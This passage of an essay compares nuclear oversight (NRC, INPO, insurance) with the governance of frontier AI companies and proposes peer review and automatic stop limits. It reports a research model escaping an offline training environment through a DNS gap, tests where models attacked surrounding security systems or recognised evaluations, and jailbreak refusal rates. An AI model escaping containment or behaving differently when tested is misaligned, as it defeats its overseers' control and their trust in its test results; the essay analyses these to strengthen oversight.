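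A regulator could license the AI company itself. The licence would cover how the company tests models, secures them and decides on releases. The company would need approval only for changes that went beyond what the regulator had already reviewed, as nuclear licensees do under section 50.59. Small developers would need protection from the paperwork, since large companies can afford compliance departments and might welcome a rule that kept rivals out. The Senate draft would have addressed this by covering only the most advanced models.

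### Changes to the NRC since 2025

The federal government has accepted much of the cost objection for reactors. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 and an executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to license plants faster and reduce unnecessary burdens. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a reason, so even a licensing regulator may be less independent than its legal powers suggest.

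On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved the largest changes to the Reactor Oversight Process since it began. Together with earlier and related changes, these cut baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The agency argues that plants have improved since 2000 and that some inspections took a lot of time and found very little. It will keep two resident inspectors at each operating plant.

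That argument doesn't fit every cut. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) notes that inspections of how companies find and fix their own faults had produced more findings than any other kind. The NRC's staff wanted to fold the team inspection of these practices into smaller annual checks. The commissioners kept it, but it will now happen every three years instead of every two, with two inspectors instead of four. Engineering inspections will also be held every three years, although the staff had recommended a yearly one.

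Earlier in 2026 the commissioners had also relaxed the graded response. Several white findings together no longer move a plant into the third column. A white finding that the company identifies itself no longer counts against it, though inspectors still follow it up. This second change could be worth copying at an AI company, where staff may hesitate to report a problem that would delay a release. The change to how findings add up is riskier, because many small faults can be the first sign of a badly run plant, as they were at Millstone.

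The staff can now change the process further without a vote of the commissioners, unless a majority of the commissioners decide that a particular change is a matter of policy. The NRC also expects to document fewer minor findings. Utility directors who used those findings to check what executives told them will have less evidence, and will depend more on their own reviewers and on INPO.

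## Peer review across an industry

INPO has no legal power over the plants it reviews. It has about 300 employees in Atlanta and 60 more on loan from the industry. Utilities pay for it and their chief executives sit on its board, according to Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, nevertheless told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". AI companies have their own industry group, but it does not conduct reviews like these.

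### How INPO reviews a plant

An INPO team typically spends about two weeks at a plant. It includes INPO employees as well as operators, engineers and maintenance supervisors from other utilities. They watch crews handle simulated emergencies, follow maintenance jobs and interview staff. A visitor who runs a similar reactor will quickly notice if a crew has stopped reading its procedures aloud. The visitors also take good ideas home, which makes utilities more willing to lend their best people.

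The team compares the plant with standards of excellence that exceed legal requirements. If the plant falls far enough short, INPO writes an "area for improvement" that records the gap and its causes, then works with the plant to close it. INPO also examines how the utility's corporate office runs its reactors, which the NRC usually does not review.

INPO has traditionally given each plant an overall grade from 1, the best, to 5. The chief executive receives the report in confidence, and a board committee like Constellation's also sees the results, but the public does not. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily, partly because INPO might otherwise stop sharing them. Secrecy probably makes the reports more candid, but it also means that most of the evidence for INPO's toughness comes from its members, its staff and a regulator that relies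 on it.

The grades matter most when other chief executives see them. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard history of INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes closed meetings where INPO's president showed the grades of every utility by name. In August 2010 Claims Journal reported that chief executives had to attend the meeting on plant evaluations, and that those with poor results had to explain to the others how they would improve. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors, but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

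INPO also monitors plants between visits. Since about 2023, every plant it monitors has reported the same kinds of data, from the condition of individual components to the number of events. INPO uses the data to decide how closely to engage with each plant. In January 2026, just under 70% were in the category that needs the least attention, and INPO aims to reach 90% by 2030. Directors who know a plant's category, and whether the plant is improving or declining, can ask questions before the next visit.

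INPO teaches directors through courses at Emory University's business school. It also runs the accreditation of utilities' training programmes, which is its only work with a direct role in NRC regulation. Every six years, a five-person panel decides whether to renew a programme's accreditation, and three of its members must come from outside the nuclear utilities.

### Why utilities put up with it

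The usual explanation, reflected in Rees's title, is that after Three Mile Island utilities realised the public and the government would punish all of them for one company's accident, so each had a reason to care how the others ran their plants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) relies on Rees's history to argue that INPO became an unusually effective case of self-regulation.

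A shared reputation can also encourage companies to keep information from the public. Trout recounts that the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to reveal damaging facts about both companies. They settled abruptly under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity for the industry. The public might have learned something useful from a trial.

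Utilities also share liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each large nuclear site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the reactors in the scheme contribute afterwards, up to about $158 million per reactor, with no more than about $25 million per reactor due in any year. With 95 reactors, the contributions could total roughly $15 billion. A company with twenty reactors could owe more than $3 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

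This gives utilities a strong financial reason to watch one another, but it can't be the whole explanation. Congress added the shared payments in 1975, and the utilities created INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Trout points out that utilities make these payments only after an accident, so before 1979 they may have thought they would never have to pay.

Ordinary insurance creates a more regular incentive. The utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer they own. NEIL requires policyholders to belong to INPO and uses INPO's inspections to help set premiums. A utility that resigned from INPO would therefore lose its insurance, and its managers would have to explain the loss to its directors. A member that did badly in inspections could pay higher premiums.

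The NRC's power over licences supports the industry's peer review. Trout cites a 1997 article by Rees and Neil Gunningham, who argue that the threat of stricter regulation helps keep self-regulation working. Trout also cites Rees's account of how INPO, when peer pressure alone was not enough, got a plant owner's two top executives removed by leaking damaging information to the NRC. The owner was almost certainly Philadelphia Electric, whose chairman and president retired after the Peach Bottom shutdown.

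### Reactor startups and INPO

Companies designing new kinds of reactors have been slower to join. In April 2026 Camacho found that Natura Resources was the only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors that belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. Oklo hoped to join the supplier programme, possibly within the year. Aalo Atomics thought it too early to commit to INPO's framework before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small reactors.

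Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that a business trying to make money will question anything that doesn't directly help it do so. Newcomers also haven't seen what established utilities believe they gain from INPO, such as fewer expensive shutdowns. Jeff Place, the INPO executive whom Gallier interviewed, said reactor developers also want to protect their designs because they compete for investors and customers. INPO has been negotiating the nondisclosure agreements it needs before it can talk to some of them.

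TerraPower joined INPO as an operating member in July, the first advanced reactor company to do so, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). It had received its construction permit in March, started building in Wyoming in April, and planned to apply for an operating licence by March 2028. Many other advanced reactor companies still have only designs. The timing suggests that INPO becomes more attractive as a company gets closer to running a reactor that it must license and insure.

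AI companies resemble the nuclear startups more than the old utilities. They compete fiercely, their designs are valuable, and many of their leaders come from the same Silicon Valley culture. But they can't say they are years away from operating anything, because their models already have more than a billion users.

### What offshore oil copied

The oil industry had a chance to copy INPO after the Deepwater Horizon explosion in April 2010, which killed eleven workers and caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The government suspended deepwater drilling for months, even for companies that had no part in BP's well. Oil companies learned, as the utilities had in 1979, how much a competitor's accident could cost them.

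That August, two INPO officials went to a meeting of the presidential commission on the spill. Claims Journal reported that the commission's co-chair, Bill Reilly, was considering a similar body for the oil industry, in addition to strong federal regulation. The commission recommended such a body in its final report in January 2011. It wanted the body to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API), because API was also the industry's main lobbyist.

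That year, API set up the Center for Offshore Safety as part of its own organization. Following INPO's example, the Center collects incident reports and performance data and shares good practices. It also accredits the firms that audit companies' safety management systems. But each operator hires its own auditor, whereas INPO sends a team that the plant did not choose. The Center also did not adopt INPO's grades, which chief executives have to defend in front of their peers, and no industry insurer requires companies to join.

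Former members of the commission followed what the industry did next and gave it a C-plus in 2012. Critics often objected that the Center still belonged to API. The industry could reply that INPO would have been hard to copy more closely. Utilities run similar plants in fixed places, and in 1979 most were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers. Oil companies bid against one another for drilling rights, and contractors who move between clients do much of the work on a rig. A reviewer from a rival company might see valuable secrets and still be unfamiliar with much of the equipment.

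Those are good reasons for a different kind of review, but they don't explain why the Center had to be part of a lobbying group. The oil industry's experience is a warning for AI companies, because it suggests that a shared scare can lead companies to create an industry body that doesn't make them uncomfortable.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager are more optimistic in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They use regulatory documents, incident statistics and case histories to draw eight lessons for AI from voluntary safety work, four from aviation and four from nuclear power. From these they develop five recommendations for industry groups and two for national regulators. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can make good use of companies' expertise and reduce risks without overburdening the companies.

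That seems right, but Simpson and colleagues chose two industries where such groups had been key to improving safety. Both industries also have regulators that can ground an aircraft or close a plant. Offshore oil has a regulator too, and its industry body was still weaker than INPO. AI companies would start with less outside pressure than any of these industries.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing AI companies have to INPO. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes technical guidance, supports safety research, and helps members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Trout thinks it might be the beginning of something like INPO, but that it has "a very long way to go".

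| | INPO | Center for Offshore Safety | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines a member | INPO staff and people from other utilities | Accredited auditors whom the operator hires | Nobody |
| How members compare | Chief executives see one another's results in private | The Center publishes combined industry data | No common grades |
| Who belongs | Every US utility with a nuclear plant | Some offshore companies | Six companies by 2024 |
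| Link to insurance | NEIL requires membership | None | None |
| Government power behind it | NRC can close a plant | Federal regulators can stop drilling | No US agency licenses models |

The Accord's signatories have promised only to hold regular meetings on standards, though these could lead to more joint work among the companies. INPO also began by writing standards, but its founders planned from the start to send people to check whether plants met them.

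The Forum and the Accord don't have the same members either. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum but did not sign the Accord. Nvidia and xAI signed it, but neither was among the Forum's six members in 2024. If the companies use the Forum to write standards under the Accord, they will need to give every company that promised to follow those standards a say. INPO's reviews work partly because every American utility with a reactor is a member.

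Trout proposes using insurance to close some of these gaps. Trout argues that a careless company can damage the whole industry's reputation while keeping the profits it made by moving faster. Even if every company means well, having more of them makes it more likely that one will misjudge a model and release something the others would have held back. Trout would therefore require the major developers by law to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one mutual insurer whose board they elect. The insurer could inspect its members and charge careless ones more, much as NEIL uses INPO's findings.

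This is the most direct way to recreate the nuclear arrangement, and it would give companies a reason to stay after the initial alarm faded. But Trout estimates that commercial insurance can cover at most about $20 billion, which is small compared with the value of the largest AI companies and the worst accidents people worry about. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, although the company did not fund the research. A board also can't create a legal mandate by itself.

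### Where antitrust law gets in the way

Closer cooperation between AI companies carries an antitrust risk that the old regional utilities hardly faced. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without much inquiry. They judge most other cooperation by its overall effect on competition, under the rule of reason. Courts would probably apply this more flexible test to a review of a competitor's security controls, but a joint promise to delay new models is much riskier.

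On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of paying subscribers across the country, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow development. They say the companies did so mainly on 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for industry-wide cooperation in an essay and the leaders of the other three responded in agreement. The plaintiffs argue that a slower pace would make subscriptions less valuable, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

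The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*) or to companies asking the government for regulation (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*). Public replies to an essay seem fairly weak evidence of a binding deal, but companies can break antitrust law without a signed contract. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described the pressure not to slow down alone.

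Amodei anticipated this problem, and in his essay he asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. But OpenAI did ask Congress whether a coordinated slowdown might break the law (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*). The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. These positions are consistent if OpenAI thinks ordinary safety work is legal and is unsure only about agreeing to slow down.

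A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to take their data. By mid-September it had reportedly become part of the annual defence bill (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The bill would cover much of the incident information that an INPO for AI would need to exchange.

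Officials were suspicious of anything broader. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to jointly limit development (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to a Law360 headline (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), implying that the leading companies wanted to protect themselves from competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse but also suggests how to structure safety talks.

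Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also opposed an exemption. The most common view in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was that existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation but that government guidance would help. One expert noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another preferred guidance because officials can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. The Chamber published the answers anonymously, so readers can't tell which experts might have clients in the industry.

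In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. An AI company that defended an agreement with its competitors to slow down by saying that competition makes models unsafe would face much the same objection.

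Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from testing models together, sharing information and pooling resources, even when this would clearly be beneficial. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller says he thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection. Companies can, for example, describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The department and the FTC are also updating their general 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

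Peer review doesn't require an agreement to slow down. INPO wants reactors to run well, which mostly means without interruption. Reviewers visiting an AI company might conclude that a model wasn't ready, but they could tell only that company's board, which would decide alone whether to delay the release. If they also told their own employer about the likely delay, the employer could time a competing release around it, and the review would start to look like the conduct in the lawsuit.

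### What a board could ask for now

A board could start by arranging reciprocal reviews with one or two competitors. Suppose Anthropic and Google each lent four engineers to the other for two weeks. The visitors would examine how the host isolates dangerous tests, how quickly staff respond to alerts, and whether the host made the repairs it promised. They wouldn't need to see how the host trains its models. The host's safety committee would receive their report on the same day as management, and the visitors would tell their own employer only general lessons that the host had cleared.

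Anthropic and OpenAI set a small precedent in the summer of 2025, when they ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. They did not review each other's internal practices, which would have required much more trust. But the exercise showed that competitors could agree on terms and publish unflattering findings about each other without a regulator forcing them to.

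The main difficulty is that reviewers can't forget what they see at a competitor. An engineer who spends two weeks there will notice what people are excited about, whatever the contract says. The companies could send security and incident response staff instead of model researchers, and keep them off competing projects for a few months afterwards. Former employees who no longer hold stock might be better still. Two companies could also agree to review each other leniently, which is more likely when only two take part. With four or five, no company would have to review its own reviewer.

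A shared evaluator would avoid most of these problems. METR has already examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a single report. Their boards could jointly ask METR or another organisation to put the same questions to every company each year. Each board would get a full report on its own company and an anonymous comparison with the others. If a committee learned that three competitors paused tests within an hour of a serious alert while its own company took two days, it could ask management to explain the delay.

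The comparison would depend on every company counting the same things, which took the nuclear industry decades to achieve. The companies could begin with a few events that are hard to dispute, such as a monitoring system that failed to run during a test or a safety repair that was more than 30 days late. A company that runs more tests will have more incidents, so the evaluator would have to adjust for the amount of testing. It should also check a sample of each company's logs, because otherwise a company might get the best score only because its staff looked least for problems.

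Anonymous figures put less pressure on executives than INPO's meetings do. With only five or six companies, though, the chief executives could probably work out which company each figure came from. It might be better to drop the anonymity and have them meet once a year to explain their own results, with the evaluator and a competition lawyer present. Each chief executive should also bring the chair of the board's safety committee. Utility directors usually hear about INPO's meetings from the executive who attended, and an executive who was embarrassed there may not give them a full account.

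If the White House task force lets the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation, boards will have some influence over its design. They could refuse to join one that lobbies, lets members choose their own reviewers, or reports only to management. They could also ask their insurers whether a good review would lower the company's premium. Insurers may say no at first, because they have little experience of AI accidents, but they would at least learn that some customers want to be inspected.

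## Release speed and poorly defined hazards

INPO's visits, the NRC's inspections and a board committee's quarterly meetings suit reactors, which change slowly and usually fail in ways engineers have already described. Frontier AI companies release new models every few weeks, and their own researchers disagree about what could go wrong. Speed is mostly a scheduling problem, which a board can reduce by deciding in advance when work has to stop. Poorly defined hazards are harder to handle because directors can't set a sensible limit without some idea of what it should prevent.

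### Restarts and releases

A US power reactor shuts down to refuel every 18 to 24 months. Workers replace roughly a third of the fuel, carry out repairs they can't do while the reactor runs, and start it again. A committee that meets quarterly therefore meets six to eight times between a reactor's restarts.

Google released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that rate it would release about seven models in a thirteen-week quarter. If a committee met once a quarter and set aside two hours for releases, it would have about 17 minutes for each model.

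Seven releases a quarter is probably close to a peak. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) implies an earlier rate of three or four a quarter, and in early September Google still had not released a flagship model that its chief executive had promised for June. Large utilities also have more restarts to follow than the operator of a single reactor. Constellation runs about twenty reactors, so its committee sees around three restarts between meetings. By this count, a fast AI company makes only about twice as many release decisions as the biggest nuclear operator makes restart decisions.

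But a restart is usually a much simpler decision. After refuelling, a reactor has the same design and power limit as before, and nearly the same safety analysis. A new model may be able to do something that no earlier model could. Some releases are minor, though. Artificial Analysis scored Gemini 4 Neon one point above Gemini 4 Carbon on its general index, at about 17% lower cost per task. A committee could leave releases like that to its staff, who could identify them with questions like those in section 50.59. The staff would still need separate tests of dangerous abilities, because a model can get much better at hacking while its general score barely changes.

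OpenAI's Astra went from first warning to release in under four weeks. The company gave the warning on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the critical level. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A committee that met only once a quarter could have missed all of this. OpenAI's SSC can meet at any time, but the company did not mention the committee in its 1 September announcement.

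### Risk during training and internal use

A utility needs an operating licence before it can load fuel into a new reactor, and fresh fuel poses little danger until the chain reaction starts. Formal permission therefore comes before most of the risk. At an AI company, a model can run for months, often with access to tools and internal systems, before the company decides whether to release it.

In July 2026 OpenAI paused internal access to a model it had trained for long tasks. Employees trying it out had seen new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests did not cover, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access.

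A more worrying case followed on 20 September, in a training environment that was supposed to be offline. A research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and used it to query an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and decided not to resume training the research model.

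Neither case involved a release. Even a committee with authority over training and internal use can't meet before every experiment, so it has to rely on rules that apply without it.

### Limits that trigger a stop

The technical specifications in a reactor's licence determine when it must shut down, so a utility's directors don't vote on the question when a generator breaks. The specifications set the values at which the reactor must shut down automatically, list the equipment that has to work while it runs, and give the crew a fixed time to repair each item. They also require regular tests of that equipment. An AI company could write similar limits for its training runs.

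| | At a reactor | A possible version at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatic stop** | Control rods drop into the core when coolant pressure falls below a set value | The run halts when a model reaches a network it should stay off |
| **Broken safety equipment** | The crew typically has three days to repair one of two backup generators, then must shut down | The run halts if its monitoring system has been down for ten minutes |
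| **Regular tests** | The crew starts each backup generator about once a month | Staff stage an escape every week and time the shutdown |
| **Restart** | The crew confirms that the required equipment works before each stage | A reviewer outside the research team confirms the repair before the run resumes |

The figures in the last column are only examples, and a company should choose its own before a run starts.

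OpenAI has begun to write such rules. The guidelines it published in late September require a training run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. In November it described its controls for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that, under these controls, training takes place offline and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that research systems can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

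These rules are useful, but the September escape shows how they could fail. Someone acknowledged the alert within three minutes, so a rule about unanswered alerts would not have stopped the run. The 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order, and in September that took more than two hours. A stricter rule would pause the run at once and keep it paused until a named person had explained in writing why the alert was harmless.

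Automatic shutdowns fail at reactors too. In February 1983, the circuit breakers that should have shut down a reactor at Salem in New Jersey did not open when they received the automatic signal, and operators shut it down by hand about 25 seconds later. Investigators discovered that the breakers had also failed three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because an operator had used the manual switch at almost the same moment. The NRC later required many plants to add a second way of opening the breakers automatically. Because a manual stop can hide an automatic failure, engineers at AI companies should check whether the automatic stop would have worked whenever somebody stops a run by hand.

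#### Hold points for planned steps

Planned work can have standing hold points, like those in CENG's work plans. After refuelling, for example, operators keep the reactor at low power until they have checked that the core behaves as engineers calculated. An AI company could set hold points before a large training run, before a model first gets tools or network access, before employees use it widely, and before the public does.

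The September guidelines create a hold point for large reinforcement learning runs. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account of the guidelines by 卜, describes the procedure. Before a team starts or continues such a run, it writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable. The case covers how the team trains the model to behave, isolates it and monitors it. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the research head or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If a flaw discovered later undermines the case, the company is to pause every run the flaw affects.

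The dissent report is the best part of this arrangement because it makes disagreeing somebody's job, so colleagues are less likely to resent it. The vetoes offer less protection than they seem to, because executives hold all of them, and after the July reorganisation OpenAI's interim head of safety reported to an executive who was also responsible for research. The SSC is to have access to the safety cases, but it isn't among the reviewers listed as having a veto. OpenAI could add a reviewer with a veto, chosen by the SSC.

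#### Delegated hold power

One committee member on call, or a senior employee of the committee, could use its hold power to stop a run or a test without waiting for a meeting. The stop might last three days unless the committee extended it, and all the members would hear about it the next morning. After a serious event, only the committee could allow a restart. This would follow the practice in a nuclear control room, where any licensed operator may shut the reactor down but a restart needs approval from more senior people.

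Executives would worry about the cost, with some reason. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring needed extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used. A delegate who stopped a large run over a false alarm would waste a lot of money, and fear of doing so might make delegates too slow to act.

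The NRC's indicator for unplanned shutdowns offers a partial solution. It counts both automatic and manual shutdowns, but a plant can have a few and keep its green rating. A single cautious shutdown therefore doesn't hurt the rating, while a long series shows that something is wrong with the plant. An AI company's board could give its delegates a similar allowance for false alarms.

### How engineers define a reactor's hazards

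Reactor limits are fairly easy to justify because engineers can point to the accident each one should prevent. They start from the accidents in the plant's design basis and make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For instance, they assume the largest cooling pipe breaks completely, the plant loses outside electricity, and an important piece of safety equipment also fails. Their calculations must still show that the metal tubes around the fuel stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

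The technical specifications keep those calculations valid. If an analysis relies on a pump delivering a certain flow of water, the crew must test the pump regularly and declare it out of service when the flow is too low.

The design basis establishes what a plant can survive but gives no overall estimate of how often an accident will happen. For that, engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks accidents down into sequences of smaller failures and estimates how likely each failure is. Take a plant that loses outside electricity once in 30 years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, the crew has a nine-in-ten chance of restoring power before the fuel overheats. Assuming that the generators fail independently, the yearly chance of core damage from this sequence is

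1/30 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1/750,000.

But the generators may share a batch of bad fuel or a wiring mistake. If a shared fault disables both one time in 1,000, the yearly chance rises to about one in 210,000, more than three times as high. Analysts estimate many such sequences and add up the results.

Shared faults can also defeat more elaborate systems. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes a B-52 bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms, and the break-up and fall defeated three of them. AI companies run a similar risk when they use one model to watch another, since both may have the same weaknesses. OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models.

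#### A number that directors can check

The plant's core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all the sequences. The NRC uses one in 10,000 per reactor-year as a benchmark. If all 95 US reactors only just met it, the expected rate would be 95 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0095 core damage accidents a year, or about one a century.

Directors can compare this benchmark with the operating record. US reactors have run for more than 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another melted core. At the benchmark rate, the expected number of accidents in that time is about 0.45, so having none is unsurprising. If the true rate were ten times higher, the expected number would be 4.5 and the chance of having none only about 1%. The record is therefore good evidence against a rate that high, but directors can't tell from it whether US reactors are just meeting the benchmark or doing far better.

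A director of a single plant would learn almost nothing by waiting for a meltdown, but can check the individual numbers that go into the estimate. If the analysis assumes that a generator fails once in 50 starts, and the generator has failed three times in the last 40, either the maintenance or the analysis probably needs attention. Directors can also learn from near misses, which can show that something has gone badly wrong before an accident happens. The NRC's staff later estimated that the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse had created about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage over a year, or 60 times the benchmark.

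### Capability thresholds

AI companies mostly define danger by what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "high" and a "critical" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the high threshold must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it, and one that reaches the critical threshold must also have them during development.

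OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places a model at the critical level for hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when a person gives it only a general goal. These descriptions are fairly clear, and a company can test for much of what they cover. Directors can learn from them when strong safeguards are necessary, but not which attacks the safeguards must stop or how often they may fail. A nuclear rule of this type might require strong containment for any reactor above a certain size, without specifying which accident it must withstand or a temperature limit.

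#### What OpenAI did about the critical level

A 2025 forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the framework lacked safeguards for the critical level more than a year before OpenAI had to devise some for Astra. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). But according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), most of the text dated from 2023, when many of its concerns were still theoretical.

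Not For Private Gain lists stopping further development of any model at the critical level as one of the framework's commitments. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra had reached the critical level.

OpenAI points out in its defence that by then it had isolated its research systems better, expanded its monitoring, and trained Astra to respect restrictions more reliably. These were sensible steps, and delaying its largest run was presumably expensive. But within a few weeks, while it was preparing to sell the model, OpenAI both wrote the standard and decided that Astra met it. Even if the decision was correct, directors had no earlier standard to compare it with.

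OpenAI's publications since August fill some of the gap. OpenAI now designs its network controls so that no single compromised program or service can give a model access to the internet. Nuclear engineers similarly assume that an important piece of equipment has failed, so this is a real step towards a design basis. The September guidelines go further by requiring a written argument for each large run. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it would be hard to make such arguments as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

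The SSC should insist that these rules go into the framework it approves, because management can easily abandon a practice that it has described only in a blog post.

#### Test results without a failure rate

The Astra announcement contains several numbers that a committee might have considered. When OpenAI tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, a large improvement on the 59% refused by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried twenty times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

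The real chance may be much lower, because OpenAI has other systems that detect misuse and restrict suspicious accounts. Estimating the risk would require knowing how often those systems fail when the model has already failed, how many capable attackers will try, and how much damage one of them could do. Nobody has reliable figures for most of this, so directors can see that Astra is safer than its predecessor on this test but can't tell whether it is safe enough.

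A result that looks even better comes from tests in which OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. A director should still ask how many tests there were, because no attempts in 300 tests would be compatible with a true rate of nearly one in 100. A company may run a popular model millions of times a day.

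Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently because of it, and OpenAI asks staff in its guidelines to track this. A perfect score may therefore mean either that the model behaves well or that it recognised the test. Tests at nuclear plants can mislead people too, for example when a crew warms up a generator before checking whether it starts from cold. But the crew has to do the cheating rather than the generator, so an inspector can watch for it.

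In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026), the SSC's newest member, estimates a 4% chance over the next year, and 15% over three years, that rapid progress in AI leads to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. The estimate covers the whole industry. For comparison, the NRC's benchmark implies slightly less than a 1% yearly chance of core damage somewhere in the United States, and Three Mile Island showed that a core can melt without killing anyone. Christiano warns that most people could die if humanity permanently lost control of superintelligent AI.

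Christiano presents these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. They are useful for deciding how urgently to act, but the SSC can't use them to decide whether to spend money on better isolation or better monitoring. A core damage frequency can guide that kind of choice because analysts calculate it from the failure rates of pumps, valves and people. Directors can see which of these contributes most to the risk and ask what it would cost to improve.

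### Oversight before measurement

Supporters of the nuclear comparison can reply that utilities also lacked such numbers at first. American regulators had licensed about fifty power reactors by 1975, when Norman Rasmussen of MIT and his team completed the Reactor Safety Study, the first full probabilistic assessment of reactor accidents. The study estimated roughly one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. In 1978 a review panel praised its method but found that it greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

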